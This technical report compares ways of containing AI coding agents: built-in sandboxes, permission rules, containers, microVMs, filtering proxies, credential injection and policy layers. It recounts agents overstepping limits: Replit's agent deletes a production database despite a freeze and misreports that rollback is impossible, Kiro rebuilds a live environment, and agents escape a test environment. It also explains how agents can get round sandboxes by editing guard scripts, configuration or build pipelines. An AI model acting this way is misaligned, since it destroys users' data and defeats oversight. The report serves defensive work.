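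Permission rules can fill some of the gaps in Claude Code's sandbox coverage. *RFC-AI-0002* (Potiuk, 2026) describes a set-up for Apache Software Foundation projects that combines rules with the sandbox. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, has to read its login token, but the agent shouldn't see the token. The sandbox lets commands read the token file, and a permission rule stops Claude Code's file-reading tool from opening it.

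This arrangement has a weakness because the sandbox exception applies to every command, not just `gh`. In Apache Magpie's current guide, *Secure agent setup*, the file instead stays unreadable inside the sandbox and `gh` runs outside it. Permission rules then require approval for `gh` commands that change anything and block those that would reveal the token.

A second agent started by the first is harder to contain. If Claude Code starts Codex as a sandboxed command, Codex inherits the sandbox's limits, so it can't contact OpenAI's servers until the user allows them. It may also need to read its own login. Apache Magpie has a tool that asks other vendors' agents to review a change. For these reasons, the project runs the tool outside Claude Code's sandbox, with an approval prompt before each use. Once the user approves, the sandbox doesn't restrict the reviewing agents.

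Anthropic concludes that its built-in sandbox isn't enough on its own for fully unattended work, even with the automatic reviewer on. For a user who watches the session and has few MCP servers or hooks, the gap is smaller than it looks in the table, because most of the unpredictable code in a programming job runs through the shell.

### What other coding agents do

Someone who adds a third or fourth agent can't assume it has a sandbox. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, each at a fixed version. It left out Claude Code because Anthropic doesn't publish its source code.

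| What restrains the agent's commands | Agents |
|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox and approvals | Codex |
| Docker container | SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| Approval settings, no isolation | Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Cline |
| A user who selects files and reviews edits | Aider |
| No isolation or approval step described | mini-swe-agent |
| Different design | Moatless Tools keeps edits in memory; Agentless doesn't let the model run commands |

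Rombaut credits mini-swe-agent with "process-level isolation" because it starts a new process for each command. But each process still has the user's permissions, so this doesn't protect the user's files. Cline saves a snapshot of the project after each tool call, which helps undo a bad edit but doesn't prevent one.

The five agents that use containers were all built mainly to fix software bugs automatically in benchmark tests, where nobody is present to approve commands. Of the five tools meant for interactive use, only Codex put operating-system limits on commands. Codex also had a second model that scored the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocked any call above 80. This was apparently an early form of Auto-review, and none of the other agents used a model this way.

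A container may hold only part of an agent. In OpenHands, the program that controls the agent stays on the host and sends instructions to a small server inside the container. This protects the host from the agent's commands, as Willison's external sandboxes do, but leaves part of the harness outside the container.

One person did the classification with coding assistants and checked their findings against the source. The classification covers software that changes quickly, and it can miss optional features, such as the sandbox that users can turn on in Gemini CLI. The broad pattern is probably reliable, but a team should check the current version of an agent before relying on its row in the table.

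### One policy for three agents

A team whose members use Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode might want agents to read GitHub issues freely but ask before publishing anything. The team could write a broad rule that requires approval for every `gh` command, and a narrower one that allows the command for reading an issue.

The same allow and ask rules can have different effects in different tools. In Claude Code, the agent has to ask before reading an issue, because ask rules take priority over allow rules. Codex also asks, because it applies the strictest matching rule. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so it asks only if the ask rule comes after the allow rule.

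Apache Magpie, which helps open-source maintainers use agents for jobs such as sorting confidential security reports, ran into this problem. Its original Claude Code settings had a broad ask rule for `gh`, and its developers expected narrower allow rules to exempt harmless commands. According to Potiuk, the agent still prompted for approval to read an issue as well as to close one. A job covering thirty issue trackers could produce a hundred prompts, and Potiuk warns that people pay too little attention to the later ones.

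The project now has two small programs for working with GitHub. One can only read, whatever arguments the agent gives it, and the other can also make changes. Each agent tool needs a rule that allows the reading program and one that requires approval for the writing program. The project writes the code for the difficult part, deciding which operations are safe, only once.

Even these two rules have to be adapted for Codex. The guide for Claude Code uses a path starting with `~`, the usual shorthand for the home directory, but Codex's rules can't match a command containing that character, so each Codex user has to generate rules with the full path on their own machine. Apache Magpie's *Codex first-class harness* describes an optional hook that rewrites the `~` path so that the same instructions work in both tools.

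Keeping the sandboxes equivalent is harder. Apache Magpie's settings for Claude Code stop commands from reading the home directory, apart from a list of exceptions, and allow network access only to named domains. Its Codex profile limits where commands can write and turns the network off, but it doesn't block reads in the home directory or have a list of allowed domains. It also has no equivalent of the Claude Code hook that sends container commands through a restricted gateway.

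Apache Magpie lists these gaps and has its set-up check report them instead of declaring the two configurations equivalent. Codex can block reads in the home directory and allow individual domains through its permission profiles, so at least two of the gaps are in the project's configuration, not in Codex. This is a common difficulty with separate policies, because when a tool gains a feature, somebody has to notice it, learn how it works and update the shared policy.

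According to Apache Magpie's *Adding a new agent harness*, a developer who adds support for another agent has to write code that reads the agent's hook messages, passes the command to the project's shared checks, and returns the answer in the agent's format. If the agent has no hooks, the guide suggests an operating-system wrapper.

If the team put all three agents in containers with the same settings, they could write one policy for files and network access that covers all three. They would still need separate permission rules to make each agent ask before publishing, because the container can't determine whether the user wanted a comment posted.

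### Operating-system limits around a whole agent

Some options fall between a sandbox built for one tool and a container. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime uses the same Seatbelt and bubblewrap limits as Claude Code's sandbox but can apply them to any process, including an agent with its MCP servers and hooks. NVIDIA's OpenShell is another such option.

To use sandbox-runtime for the failing test, the programmer writes a settings file that lists where the agent may write and which domains it may contact. Anthropic says Claude Code needs to write to the project, its own configuration files and a temporary directory. It also needs network access to Anthropic's servers. The programmer then starts Claude Code with the `srt` command. Node, the compilers and other programs on the host still work, so the programmer doesn't need to build a container image.

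The same command can wrap a single MCP server. A programmer who is happy with Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands can therefore restrict a server they don't trust without moving the rest of the session.

Other products use sandbox-runtime. Apache Magpie runs the whole of Goose, another coding agent, inside it. GitLab uses it for the AI jobs on its Duo Agent Platform, which can write only to the current directory and `/tmp` and cannot read the user's SSH keys. The prototypes that Willison describes also work across agent tools, because all three use the same protocols, but they leave the harness outside the boundary.

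These wrappers weaken the argument that only containers offer protection that works across tools. But sandbox-runtime is still a beta research preview, and Anthropic warns that its configuration format may change. Agents running in it share the host's kernel. Each agent also needs access to its own configuration directory and model provider, so one settings file may not suit every agent.

Putting everything inside one boundary also means the limits have to be loose enough for the part that needs the most access. The harness needs to contact Anthropic and change Claude Code's configuration, but a test command doesn't. A single wrapper around both gives the test command that access too. Claude Code's narrower sandbox can block it because the harness runs outside the sandbox.

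Where the built-in sandbox can be made to work inside a container or virtual machine, combining the two keeps these tighter limits on commands and gives the best coverage of the options here.

### Files that run outside later

An altered copy of Prettier, as in OpenAI's example, and a Git hook left in a writable mount both get past a boundary because a trusted program outside it uses something the agent has changed, even though the agent stays within its limits. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls this a "trust handoff" flaw, and that several recent attacks on coding agents worked this way without breaking the sandbox itself.

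An agent's own configuration is a particularly sensitive target. If a process inside sandbox-runtime can write to all of Claude Code's configuration files, it can add a hook, a permission rule or an MCP server that takes effect the next time the user starts Claude Code outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore advises users to block writes to the configuration paths Claude Code loads these from.

Sandbox-runtime protects several dangerous files at the top of the project, including Git hooks, the project's list of MCP servers and shell start-up files. On macOS, the operating system checks each write, so this protection extends to repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, sandbox-runtime lists the files to protect when it starts, so it doesn't protect anything created afterwards. Anthropic recommends reviewing the writable paths after an unattended run and, on Linux,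 anything created during the session.

The programs that check an agent's actions need protection as well. Apache Magpie has a guard script that a hook runs before shell commands. If a project uses the copy stored in its repository, the agent can edit that copy. Codex asks the user to review a hook again when its definition changes, but not when the script it calls changes. Apache Magpie recommends installing the guard outside any directory the agent can write to.

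Moving more of the user's tools inside the boundary also helps. A dev container runs the editor's build tools, so an altered formatter would probably run inside it too and couldn't read the host's home directory. The fix still has to leave the boundary, so someone has to review it.

### When the protection doesn't start

A control fails open if it lets work continue when it can't provide protection. Claude Code's and GitLab's built-in sandboxes both fail open by default.

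In GitLab's case, the AI job (called a flow) also loses its network limits. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, any list of allowed domains stops applying, including one set by an administrator, so the flow can contact anything the machine running it can reach. A company's network policy may therefore have no effect on some of its flows.

An administrator or the owner of a top-level group can require the sandbox, and jobs then fail if it isn't available. Individual projects can't turn this requirement off. But GitLab checks only for a program called `srt`, and a project that supplies its own container image or set-up script can give any program that name. GitLab says the requirement "cannot guarantee isolation" for flows in such projects.

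The set-up script runs outside the sandbox. According to GitLab's *Security considerations*, it runs with the access tokens of whoever started the flow, even if someone else wrote it. Anyone who can edit the script can therefore influence what runs under a colleague's identity, even if the later part of the job is sandboxed.

Failing open is reasonable when the sandbox is an extra precaution and a person still approves each risky action. It is much harder to defend when the user has turned off the prompts because they were relying on the sandbox, since a failure then leaves the agent with the same access as one running in bypass mode on the host.

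Hooks can fail open too. Codex skips a hook that the user hasn't marked as trusted, and lets the command continue if a hook crashes or takes too long. It also doesn't run the hook again when the agent types more input into a program that is already running. A guard that depends on hooks can catch mistakes, but the operating system's limits have to work without it.

Sandbox-runtime is safer. It won't start if its settings file is invalid, and if the default file is missing, it starts with no network access and very few writable directories. A user who thinks their own settings are active should notice the mistake, because the agent will have too little access and run into errors.

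A simple test is to ask the agent to do something harmless that the sandbox should block, such as creating an empty file outside the writable directories. Apache Magpie separates this live test from checking the configuration, because the operating system may not be enforcing a rule even if it is written correctly. Its Claude Code set-up also shows in the terminal whether a session has a sandbox.

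### What an organisation can enforce

Anthropic says the built-in sandbox, which covers only shell commands, is the only form of isolation that Claude Code enforces itself, so broader protections may be harder for a company to require.

| Approach | What an organisation can require | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Sandbox on for every Claude Code user | Developers can add commands that run outside it |
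| Dev container | Standard settings in each repository | Developers can start the agent on the host |
| Custom container or virtual machine | An approved image, if other software blocks installation elsewhere | Depends on that software |
| Codex settings stored in a project | Reviewed settings and command rules | They load only if the user trusts the project |
| GitLab's sandbox | Jobs fail if the sandbox is missing | Projects can supply their own image or set-up script |

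A rule enforced by Claude Code has no effect on Codex or OpenCode. A company that allows all three has to manage each one separately, or use device-management software to block agents from running outside an approved container. That software also has to cover new agents, which employees may install within minutes of their release.

Companies have more control when agents run on central machines instead of employees' laptops, because an employee can't move a job out of the sandbox by changing a local setting. GitLab's experience shows that central machines aren't enough if the project can choose the software that creates the sandbox. GitLab recommends restricting network traffic on the machine that runs the job, or through the system that manages its containers, so that the limits still apply when the sandbox fails.

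## Network access and credentials inside the boundary

Limits on files and processes protect the machine the agent runs on, but not the remote services it can log in to, and many jobs require the agent to log in to at least one.

### A sound container and a deleted table

Suppose the failing test checks how an online shop stores its orders. The programmer runs the agent in a microVM with its own copy of the project and nothing else from the host. The copy includes a `.env` file with a token for the shop's production database, which holds customers' live orders. The database accepts commands over the web, and the programmer has allowed connections to it so that the agent can look up the layout of the orders table.

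The test fails because the table lacks a column that the new code expects. The agent decides to delete the table and create it again with the extra column. The token and the command are both valid, so the database deletes the table.

The microVM contained the agent as designed, and the programmer's own files are intact. But the orders in the database are gone, and a stronger boundary would not have protected them, because the database accepts commands from anyone who has the token. The scenario is plausible. Docker warns that an agent may read a production password in a `.env` file as ordinary project context before the user has typed a second request.

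A read-only token would have prevented the deletion. The database checks the token's rights itself, so it rejects a delete command whichever program sends it. The agent could still look up the table's layout, which is all it needed. But it could also read every customer's order, so a token for a test database with invented orders would be better.

A permission rule is less reliable. The programmer could deny any command that contains `DROP TABLE`, the database instruction for deleting a table, but the agent might write the same instruction into a Python script and run the script. The rule works better if the agent has no token and can reach the database only through one tool, such as an MCP server, because the rule then has to cover only one route.

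An automatic reviewer could recognise that a request to fix a test doesn't cover deleting a table, but reviewers miss some dangerous actions, and this one could be hard to spot. Many test suites clear the database before each run so that every test starts from the same state. If the `.env` file points the suite at the production database, `npm test` deletes the orders, and the reviewer receives only a command that the user has probably approved dozens of times. The read-only token would still prevent the deletion.

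If a job only needs to read data, the first fix is to give it a read-only token. Some jobs have to write, such as one that converts live orders to a new format. A narrower token may still help there, for instance one that can change rows but can't delete tables. Among the changes the token allows, a rule, a reviewer or a person has to separate those the user wanted from the rest.

### Replit's deleted database

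In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building an app with the AI agent on Replit, a cloud platform for writing and running software. He had declared a code freeze, during which nobody is supposed to change anything, but the agent deleted the production database. The Japanese technology site @IT reports that more than 1,200 records were lost and that Lemkin had told the agent eleven times not to make changes.

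The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was only a demo but contained real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. According to The Stack, a technology news site, he said Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. The company began separating development and production databases automatically. Fortune reports that it also improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

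At the time, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online. A read-only token would therefore have blocked ordinary development as well as the deletion, since an app under construction has to write to its database. Giving development its own database was the right fix, because the agent can then have full rights over it and no token for the production database.

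A container around the agent would not have helped, because the agent was already working in Replit's cloud and had legitimate access to the database. A permission rule that required approval for deletions probably would have prevented the loss. An automatic reviewer might have too, because the freeze was an explicit instruction in the conversation. Lemkin's eleven instructions failed because they were only text in a prompt, and no program outside the model enforced them.

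### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage of Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Reuters' summary of the story.

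In a reply that GeekWire gives the title *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It says the event was very limited, affected one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and it calls the newspaper's claim of a second outage "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, and that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions in AWS) with broader rights than expected.

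These accounts are partly compatible. A misconfigured role explains how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did, and Amazon's post doesn't address the reported deletion. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. Docker replies that a person would probably have asked a colleague before rebuilding a live system to fix a small bug, which seems likely but can't be proven.

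On either account, a role limited to what the repair needed would have prevented the outage. Mandatory peer review for production access, which Amazon added afterwards, probably would have too. Kiro's approval prompts evidently didn't prevent it, but it is unclear from Amazon's statements whether the engineer approved the action or had configured Kiro to act without approval. Isolating Kiro on the engineer's computer wouldn't have helped, because the damage was in a remote system that accepted the engineer's role.

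According to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, has since written that an agent working for an employee should inherit at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs call for fewer. The advice to grant fewer matters more here. If Docker's account is correct, Kiro had the same access as the engineer, so it stayed within Garman's limit and still caused an outage.

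ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* describes a new AWS service, IAM for Agents, that gives every agent and subagent its own identity and credentials. Systems could then tell an agent apart from the engineer using it, so a company could give the agent less access than the engineer has.

### How a filtering proxy decides

A user who has to leave a credential inside the boundary can still limit where the agent connects. A filtering proxy enforces an allowlist of permitted destinations. If the isolated environment has no other way out, every outbound request has to pass through the proxy.

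Cloudflare rents out sandboxes for agents and lets developers write code that handles each outgoing request. Its *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) gives an example of a proxy that checks the host name in the requested address against a list of allowed hosts. The proxy forwards the request if the host is listed and otherwise returns the error "Forbidden".

Under GitHub's *Network Permissions*, a user can allow a whole group of domains at once, such as those that Node projects need, and then block individual ones. Blocking a domain also blocks its subdomains, and blocked entries override allowed ones. Claude Code's cloud sessions default to a network level called Trusted, at which Anthropic says a session can reach only package registries and other listed domains through its own network.

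The list can also change during a job. In Cloudflare's example, a sandbox can reach GitHub and npm while it copies a repository and installs the libraries, and then loses web access. This would suit the failing test, because the tests may need no internet connection. But a harness inside the sandbox still has to contact the company that runs the model.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can check which server a program is contacting but can't read what it sends. Cloudflare's proxy can decrypt a request, read it and pass it on. For each sandbox, Cloudflare creates a temporary certificate authority, which certifies the identity of websites, and the sandbox trusts it by default.

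A proxy that can read requests can do more than check domain names. For example, a developer can set it to allow only GET requests, which normally fetch information without changing anything. This restricts the agent much as a read-only token would, even if the service issues only tokens with full rights. It doesn't prevent leaks, though, because the agent can put data in the URL of a GET request.

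### What still gets through

An allowlist limits where an agent can send data, but the agent can still send data to any destination on the list. Anthropic warns that under any kind of isolation, an agent with network access can leak whatever it can read.

A domain name also doesn't identify the recipient very well. GitHub serves all users' repositories from the same domain, so a proxy that checks only the name can't distinguish a push to the user's project from an upload to a stranger's. Allowing GitHub would therefore have let the Nx upload through. Even the shortest practical allowlist usually includes the model provider, which receives the files the agent reads.

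An agent can also use a permitted service to get around its own network limits. Suppose the proxy allows access only to GitHub, and the agent pushes a change to the project's automated build instructions. GitHub's servers, which have looser limits than the agent, may then run those instructions with their own internet connection and any secrets the project has stored for its builds.

Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, mentions this problem in a footnote to *Agent Safety is a Box* (2026). He writes that limiting an agent's tools works only if the tools can't be "deputized" to have unexpected side effects. He thinks cloud services already provide much of this protection, because they are designed on the assumption that clients may be hostile, and they restrict each client's access. This defends well against a client that tries to exceed its rights. In the build example,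 though, the agent stays within its rights, because the user allowed it to push. Before adding a service to the list, the user should consider everything the service will do for the account the agent is using.

Agents may also get past the network limits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated test of hacking skills had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

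### Keeping the secret outside

Credential injection keeps an agent from leaking a token by never giving it the token. The agent holds a meaningless placeholder string, and a proxy outside the boundary adds the real token to its requests.

Suppose the agent has fixed the test and is ready to push its work to GitHub. It sends a request containing the placeholder. The proxy recognises GitHub's address, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request. GitHub accepts the push as usual, and the reply goes back to the agent without the token.

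Cloudflare compares this with the usual methods. Putting an ordinary token inside the sandbox is the simplest, but the user has to trust every program there not to leak it. The sandbox can instead prove its identity and receive a token that expires quickly, which reduces the damage from a leak, but many services don't support this.

Cloudflare and Anthropic use injection in their cloud products. AWS uses it in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that runs on the user's own machine (Help Net Security, *Strands Box*).

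| | Cloudflare Sandboxes | Claude Code cloud sessions | AWS Strands Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | Cloudflare's servers | A virtual machine that Anthropic manages | A Mac with Apple silicon |
| What adds the secret | Code that the developer writes | Anthropic's GitHub proxy | A network gateway |
| Which secrets it covers | Any that the code adds to a web request | GitHub credentials | API keys the user configures, and AWS credentials |
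| What the agent holds | No secret | Credentials limited to repository access | Placeholders for API keys |

Cloudflare's version is the most flexible. Its code can, for instance, choose a different token for each sandbox, but somebody has to write that code. Anthropic's version requires almost no work from the user. Anthropic keeps the GitHub credentials encrypted on its own servers and never lets them enter the session's virtual machine. But this protection covers only GitHub, so a database password that the user adds to the session would presumably be inside the virtual machine with the agent.

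Each request to AWS contains a signature computed with the secret key rather than the key itself, so swapping a placeholder for the real key wouldn't work. Strands Box's gateway signs these requests itself. Similarly, the proxy in NVIDIA's OpenShell removes the placeholder and signs the request again with the real credentials, according to NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing*.

This protects well against theft. Malicious code like the Nx packages would find only placeholders for the keys that the proxy handles. A stolen token can work from anywhere until its owner revokes it, but an attacker without the token can use its access only through the sandbox.

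Credential injection does not prevent misuse. In the production-database example, the proxy would attach the real token to the delete command, and the database would delete the table as before.

Docker's *Credentials* describes the same limitation with SSH keys. Docker Sandboxes can leave the private key on the host and let programs in the sandbox request signatures made with it. A malicious program couldn't copy the key, but it could use the signatures to log in to any server that accepts the key, as long as the sandbox is running and the network policy allows the connection.

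The proxy also has to be able to parse the traffic. Cloudflare's code handles web requests, but many databases use their own protocols, so database passwords may have to stay inside the sandbox. When the proxy can parse the traffic, a developer can also restrict which requests receive a credential. For example, the proxy could attach the database token only to requests that read data.

### Rules that apply across tools

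Brooker argues for a "strong, deterministic, exact" layer of control outside the agent. He thinks the flexibility that makes agents useful also makes it hard to guarantee anything by trying to constrain what they think. His example is a company that lets an agent issue refunds. If the outside layer allows only one refund per order, up to the purchase price, the company can work out the most it could lose, whatever a prompt injection leads the agent to try.

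Ordinary permissions can't express many rules of this kind. Brooker's post includes a sample policy that permits refunds under $500. As written, it checks each refund separately, so it would also permit a hundred refunds of $499. A limit on the total requires a record of what the agent has already done. Brooker adds that ordinary permissions tend not to work across several tools.

Strands Box keeps such a record. According to Help Net Security, it sends the agent's actions through four checkpoints, which handle shell commands, Python code, MCP servers and network traffic. Each checkpoint applies the user's rules, written in a policy language called Dogwood, and refuses anything they don't permit. Seatbelt is meant to close off routes that bypass the checkpoints.

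All four checkpoints add to one history, so a rule can connect actions by different tools. For example, a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a directory of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. A permission rule that matches the text of a command can't do this.

One of Brooker's example rules lets the agent run `git push` only after the tests pass, which would suit the failing-test job. The rule would have to require a successful run since the last code change, because otherwise the agent could pass the tests, change the code and push it untested. The agent could also satisfy the rule by weakening the test.

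Another of his examples caps spending through a payments service at $100 a day, which also stops a long series of small payments. Rules tied to clock time were still a planned feature of Dogwood in August, according to InfoQ (2026), so "a day" may have meant any 24 hours. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to Slack three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent has the information it needs to wait.

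In the production-database example, a rule at the network checkpoint could block deletions from any program, including the test suite, if the checkpoint can read the requests. This would be stronger than a rule on command text. Jobs with legitimate deletions would still need a person or an automatic reviewer.

The rules and the shared history don't cover reads and writes of files that users let the agent access directly. If users give it direct access to the customer-data directory, the rule about web requests never takes effect. The history also contains sensitive material from the agent's tool calls, so its owner has to protect it and decide how long to keep it.

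Brooker acknowledges that Strands Box depends on more trusted code than simpler sandboxes do, including complex code such as interpreters and programs that intercept network protocols. AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it extensively. But Brooker says that more code means more opportunity for bugs, and that "bugs could mean bypassed policy". Strands Box is still a developer preview, so such bugs have had little time to surface in real use.

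The rules can contain mistakes too. Brooker admits that Dogwood can look hard to read and write, though he says the best coding agents already write it well. AWS Greenlight, which AWS released in preview at the end of 2026, is meant to help with this. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and its records of past tool calls. Greenlight then uses mathematical logic to find conflicting rules and any routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a change, the company can see which past calls the change would have blocked.

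If this search finds no way to break a rule, the result is a mathematical proof. But Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports AWS's caveat that the proof covers only the rules and system the customer has described. If the customer hasn't described the production token in the `.env` file, the proof doesn't cover what an agent could do with it.

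Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Observer that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent's environment and the security controls, customers need ways to test those controls independently. Large companies also run agents on several clouds and want to govern them together, and she doesn't think the industry has fully solved that problem.

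## Set-up work, speed and the choice for a given job

Someone has to build a container or microVM, keep it up to date and accept any loss of speed. If that is too much work or makes the job too slow, a built-in sandbox is the better default, even though it covers less of the session.

### What puts people off

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Twenty-six of those 68 were running agents in an isolated environment, seven had stopped doing so, and 35 had never tried.

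Among the 33 current and former users, eight complained about having to set up their shell, tools and logins from scratch, and eight about getting ports and networking to work. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. Six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

Of the 35 people who had never tried a sandbox, though, 21 had never considered it and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult, so difficulty doesn't explain why most of them hadn't tried one.

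Prasakis recruited respondents through his own contacts, a start-up community and his university, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He treats the results as an informal signal and thinks real use is well below 38%. He also built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, so he has an interest in the problem. Still, the answers suggest that set-up is a bigger obstacle than speed.

### Rebuilding a laptop in an image

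If the agent fixes the failing test in a container, the container needs Node, the project's packages and perhaps a test database. The programmer's laptop already has them, which is why OpenAI chose to restrict the agent's commands on the laptop itself.

Setting up Fedora Magazine's example microVM requires an image with Claude Code and the project's system packages, a file that sets the mounts, memory and processor cores, and a start-up script. The mounts also need labels, or Fedora's access controls will block the microVM from the project. An older version of the microVM software had a bug that stopped the Enter key from working in the agent. The writer eventually put everything into a script with three commands, which avoids repeating most of this work for the next project. The image still has to be rebuilt when the project needs a new system package.

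Compiled packages cause another problem, because those installed on a Mac generally won't run in a Linux container. Reinstalling them inside the container can break the Mac's copy if the project is mounted, because both systems then use the same directory. The usual solution is to keep the container's packages in a separate volume, as Fedora Magazine's example does.

Ready-made products save much of this work. Docker's `sbx run codex` starts Codex in a microVM with the current directory, and the user can sign in through a browser on the host. Prasakis tested Docker Sandboxes, SideKernel and three other microVM sandboxes on 23 tasks related to the complaints in his survey. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, and the others passed 12. He was both a developer and the tester. A pass meant only that a feature existed, even if it was awkward to use.

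None of the five notified programs in the sandbox when a file changed on the host, so a development server that reloads after each edit might miss changes the user makes in an editor outside the sandbox. Three of the five also required the user to list the ports before starting the sandbox.

Some tools can't run in a Linux container. Xcode, Apple's program for building iPhone and Mac apps, needs macOS. Prasakis says a Linux microVM is also unsuitable for testing native Mac apps.

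Built-in sandboxes take less work to start using. Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. Later, when a tool needs access to another directory or domain, the user has to decide whether to allow it.

Wrapping a whole agent in operating-system limits takes more care. For example, Anthropic says Claude Code running inside sandbox-runtime also needs access to two domains to sign in with a Claude account. On Linux, write permissions apply only to paths that already exist, so on a new machine the user has to create Claude Code's configuration paths first.

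Hartman (2026) tried to write his own macOS sandbox profile for the whole of Codex but gave up, because Codex inspected so much of the system at start-up that he would have had to allow almost everything. He used Apple's container software instead. This is only one person's experience, but it shows that writing a sandbox policy can be harder than building a container image.

### How long a sandbox takes to start

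Khan (2026), in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, timed 50 starts on each of three systems. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, compared Docker with Sandlock, their own tool for applying Linux limits to a single command.

| What started | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---:|
| Docker container (Khan) | Azure virtual machine, two virtual processors, SSD | 568 ms |
| Docker container (Khan) | Same, with a hard disk | 1,157 ms |
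| Docker container (Khan) | Mac with an M1 Pro chip, Docker Desktop | 1,528 ms |
| Docker container that prints one line (Wang and Zheng) | Workstation with a Ryzen 5 5500U processor | About 260 ms |
| Sandlock, same command (Wang and Zheng) | Same | About 6 ms |

Khan's figures are for a very small Linux image. On the SSD, start-up times for images between 5 and 155 MB differed by only 2.5%, so trimming an image won't make it start much faster there.

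Starting a microVM doesn't necessarily take longer. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts the boot time of Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, in the low hundreds of milliseconds, and Fedora Magazine gives a similar range for microVMs in general.

Wang and Zheng argue that containers start too slowly for agents, which may run dozens of short commands a minute. This is a good argument against starting a new container for every command, but not against using one container for the whole session. By their figures, running 500 commands in 500 new containers would add a little over two minutes, while a single container would add about a quarter of a second and Sandlock about two and a half seconds.

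The longer delay often comes from installing what the job needs. *Readie* (2026) attributes the slow start of agents' code sandboxes to loading libraries and data. Its system starts sandboxes from snapshots that already have the libraries and data in memory, which reduced both start-up and total time in a test on 15,000 scripts. A programmer with one project can get some of this benefit by putting the packages in the image or in a volume that survives between sessions.

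### How much slower the work runs

gVisor slows programs down by handling their system calls itself. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare setting, reports that it added 2–5 ms to each new network connection and about 20–40% to the time for reading files in sequence. The model took 500–3,000 ms to respond, so the extra network time hardly mattered.

*Caging the Agents* dismisses the file overhead for the same reason, but a coding agent often has to wait while a test suite reads thousands of files. Suppose an hour-long session consists of 40 minutes waiting for the model and 20 minutes running tests. If gVisor makes the tests 30% slower, the session takes 66 minutes, or 10% longer. The slowdown would be greater for a project with a very slow test suite.

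Ordinary containers can also slow some work down. Wang and Zheng found that the Redis database handled about 76% as many requests in Docker as it did directly on the machine when serving 50 clients at once. Running it in Sandlock caused no measurable slowdown. This is weak evidence about coding sessions, because one of Sandlock's developers works for the company behind it and a busy database isn't much like a test suite.

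Where a container stores its files can matter more. On Khan's SSD system, large writes were far slower to the container's own file system than to a volume, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the paper gives two very different ratios. Creating many small files was faster without a volume, and large writes on the Mac showed no significant difference, so moving everything to a volume won't speed up every project.

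Full virtual machines and microVMs are harder to judge from recent work. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) found that a web server handled the least traffic under Kata, which runs containers in light virtual machines. But the test used a specialised ARM system that hides data from the server's operator, so the result is weak evidence about performance on a developer's laptop.

### Programs that behave differently

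A program that works elsewhere may also fail in a sandbox. The Chinese technology company Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports on 74,379 coding tasks that the company ran both in gVisor and in ordinary containers. The pass rate was 86.78% in ordinary containers, while in gVisor it rose from 85.18% to 86.91% after fixes.

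The totals are nearly equal, but they can obscure individual failures. In one group of 89 tasks, all passed in ordinary containers, but two still failed in gVisor after the fixes. Some failures came from the tests themselves. For example, a Gradle build failed often in gVisor, but it also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container. One part of the build was deleting files while another was writing them. The usual package managers for JavaScript and Rust rarely needed special treatment.

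Tan and colleagues recommend running a failed test in an ordinary container before blaming the sandbox. Without this check, an agent told to make every test pass might change correct code to work around a fault in the sandbox.

Snowflake's *Rebuilding Snowpark's Execution Sandbox with gVisor* (2026) describes a more difficult move. Snowflake's cloud data service lets customers run their own Python, Java and Scala code. Its old sandbox had a list of permitted system calls, which engineers had to keep extending as customers used new packages. Some packages needed calls that were too dangerous to permit, so Snowflake switched to gVisor.

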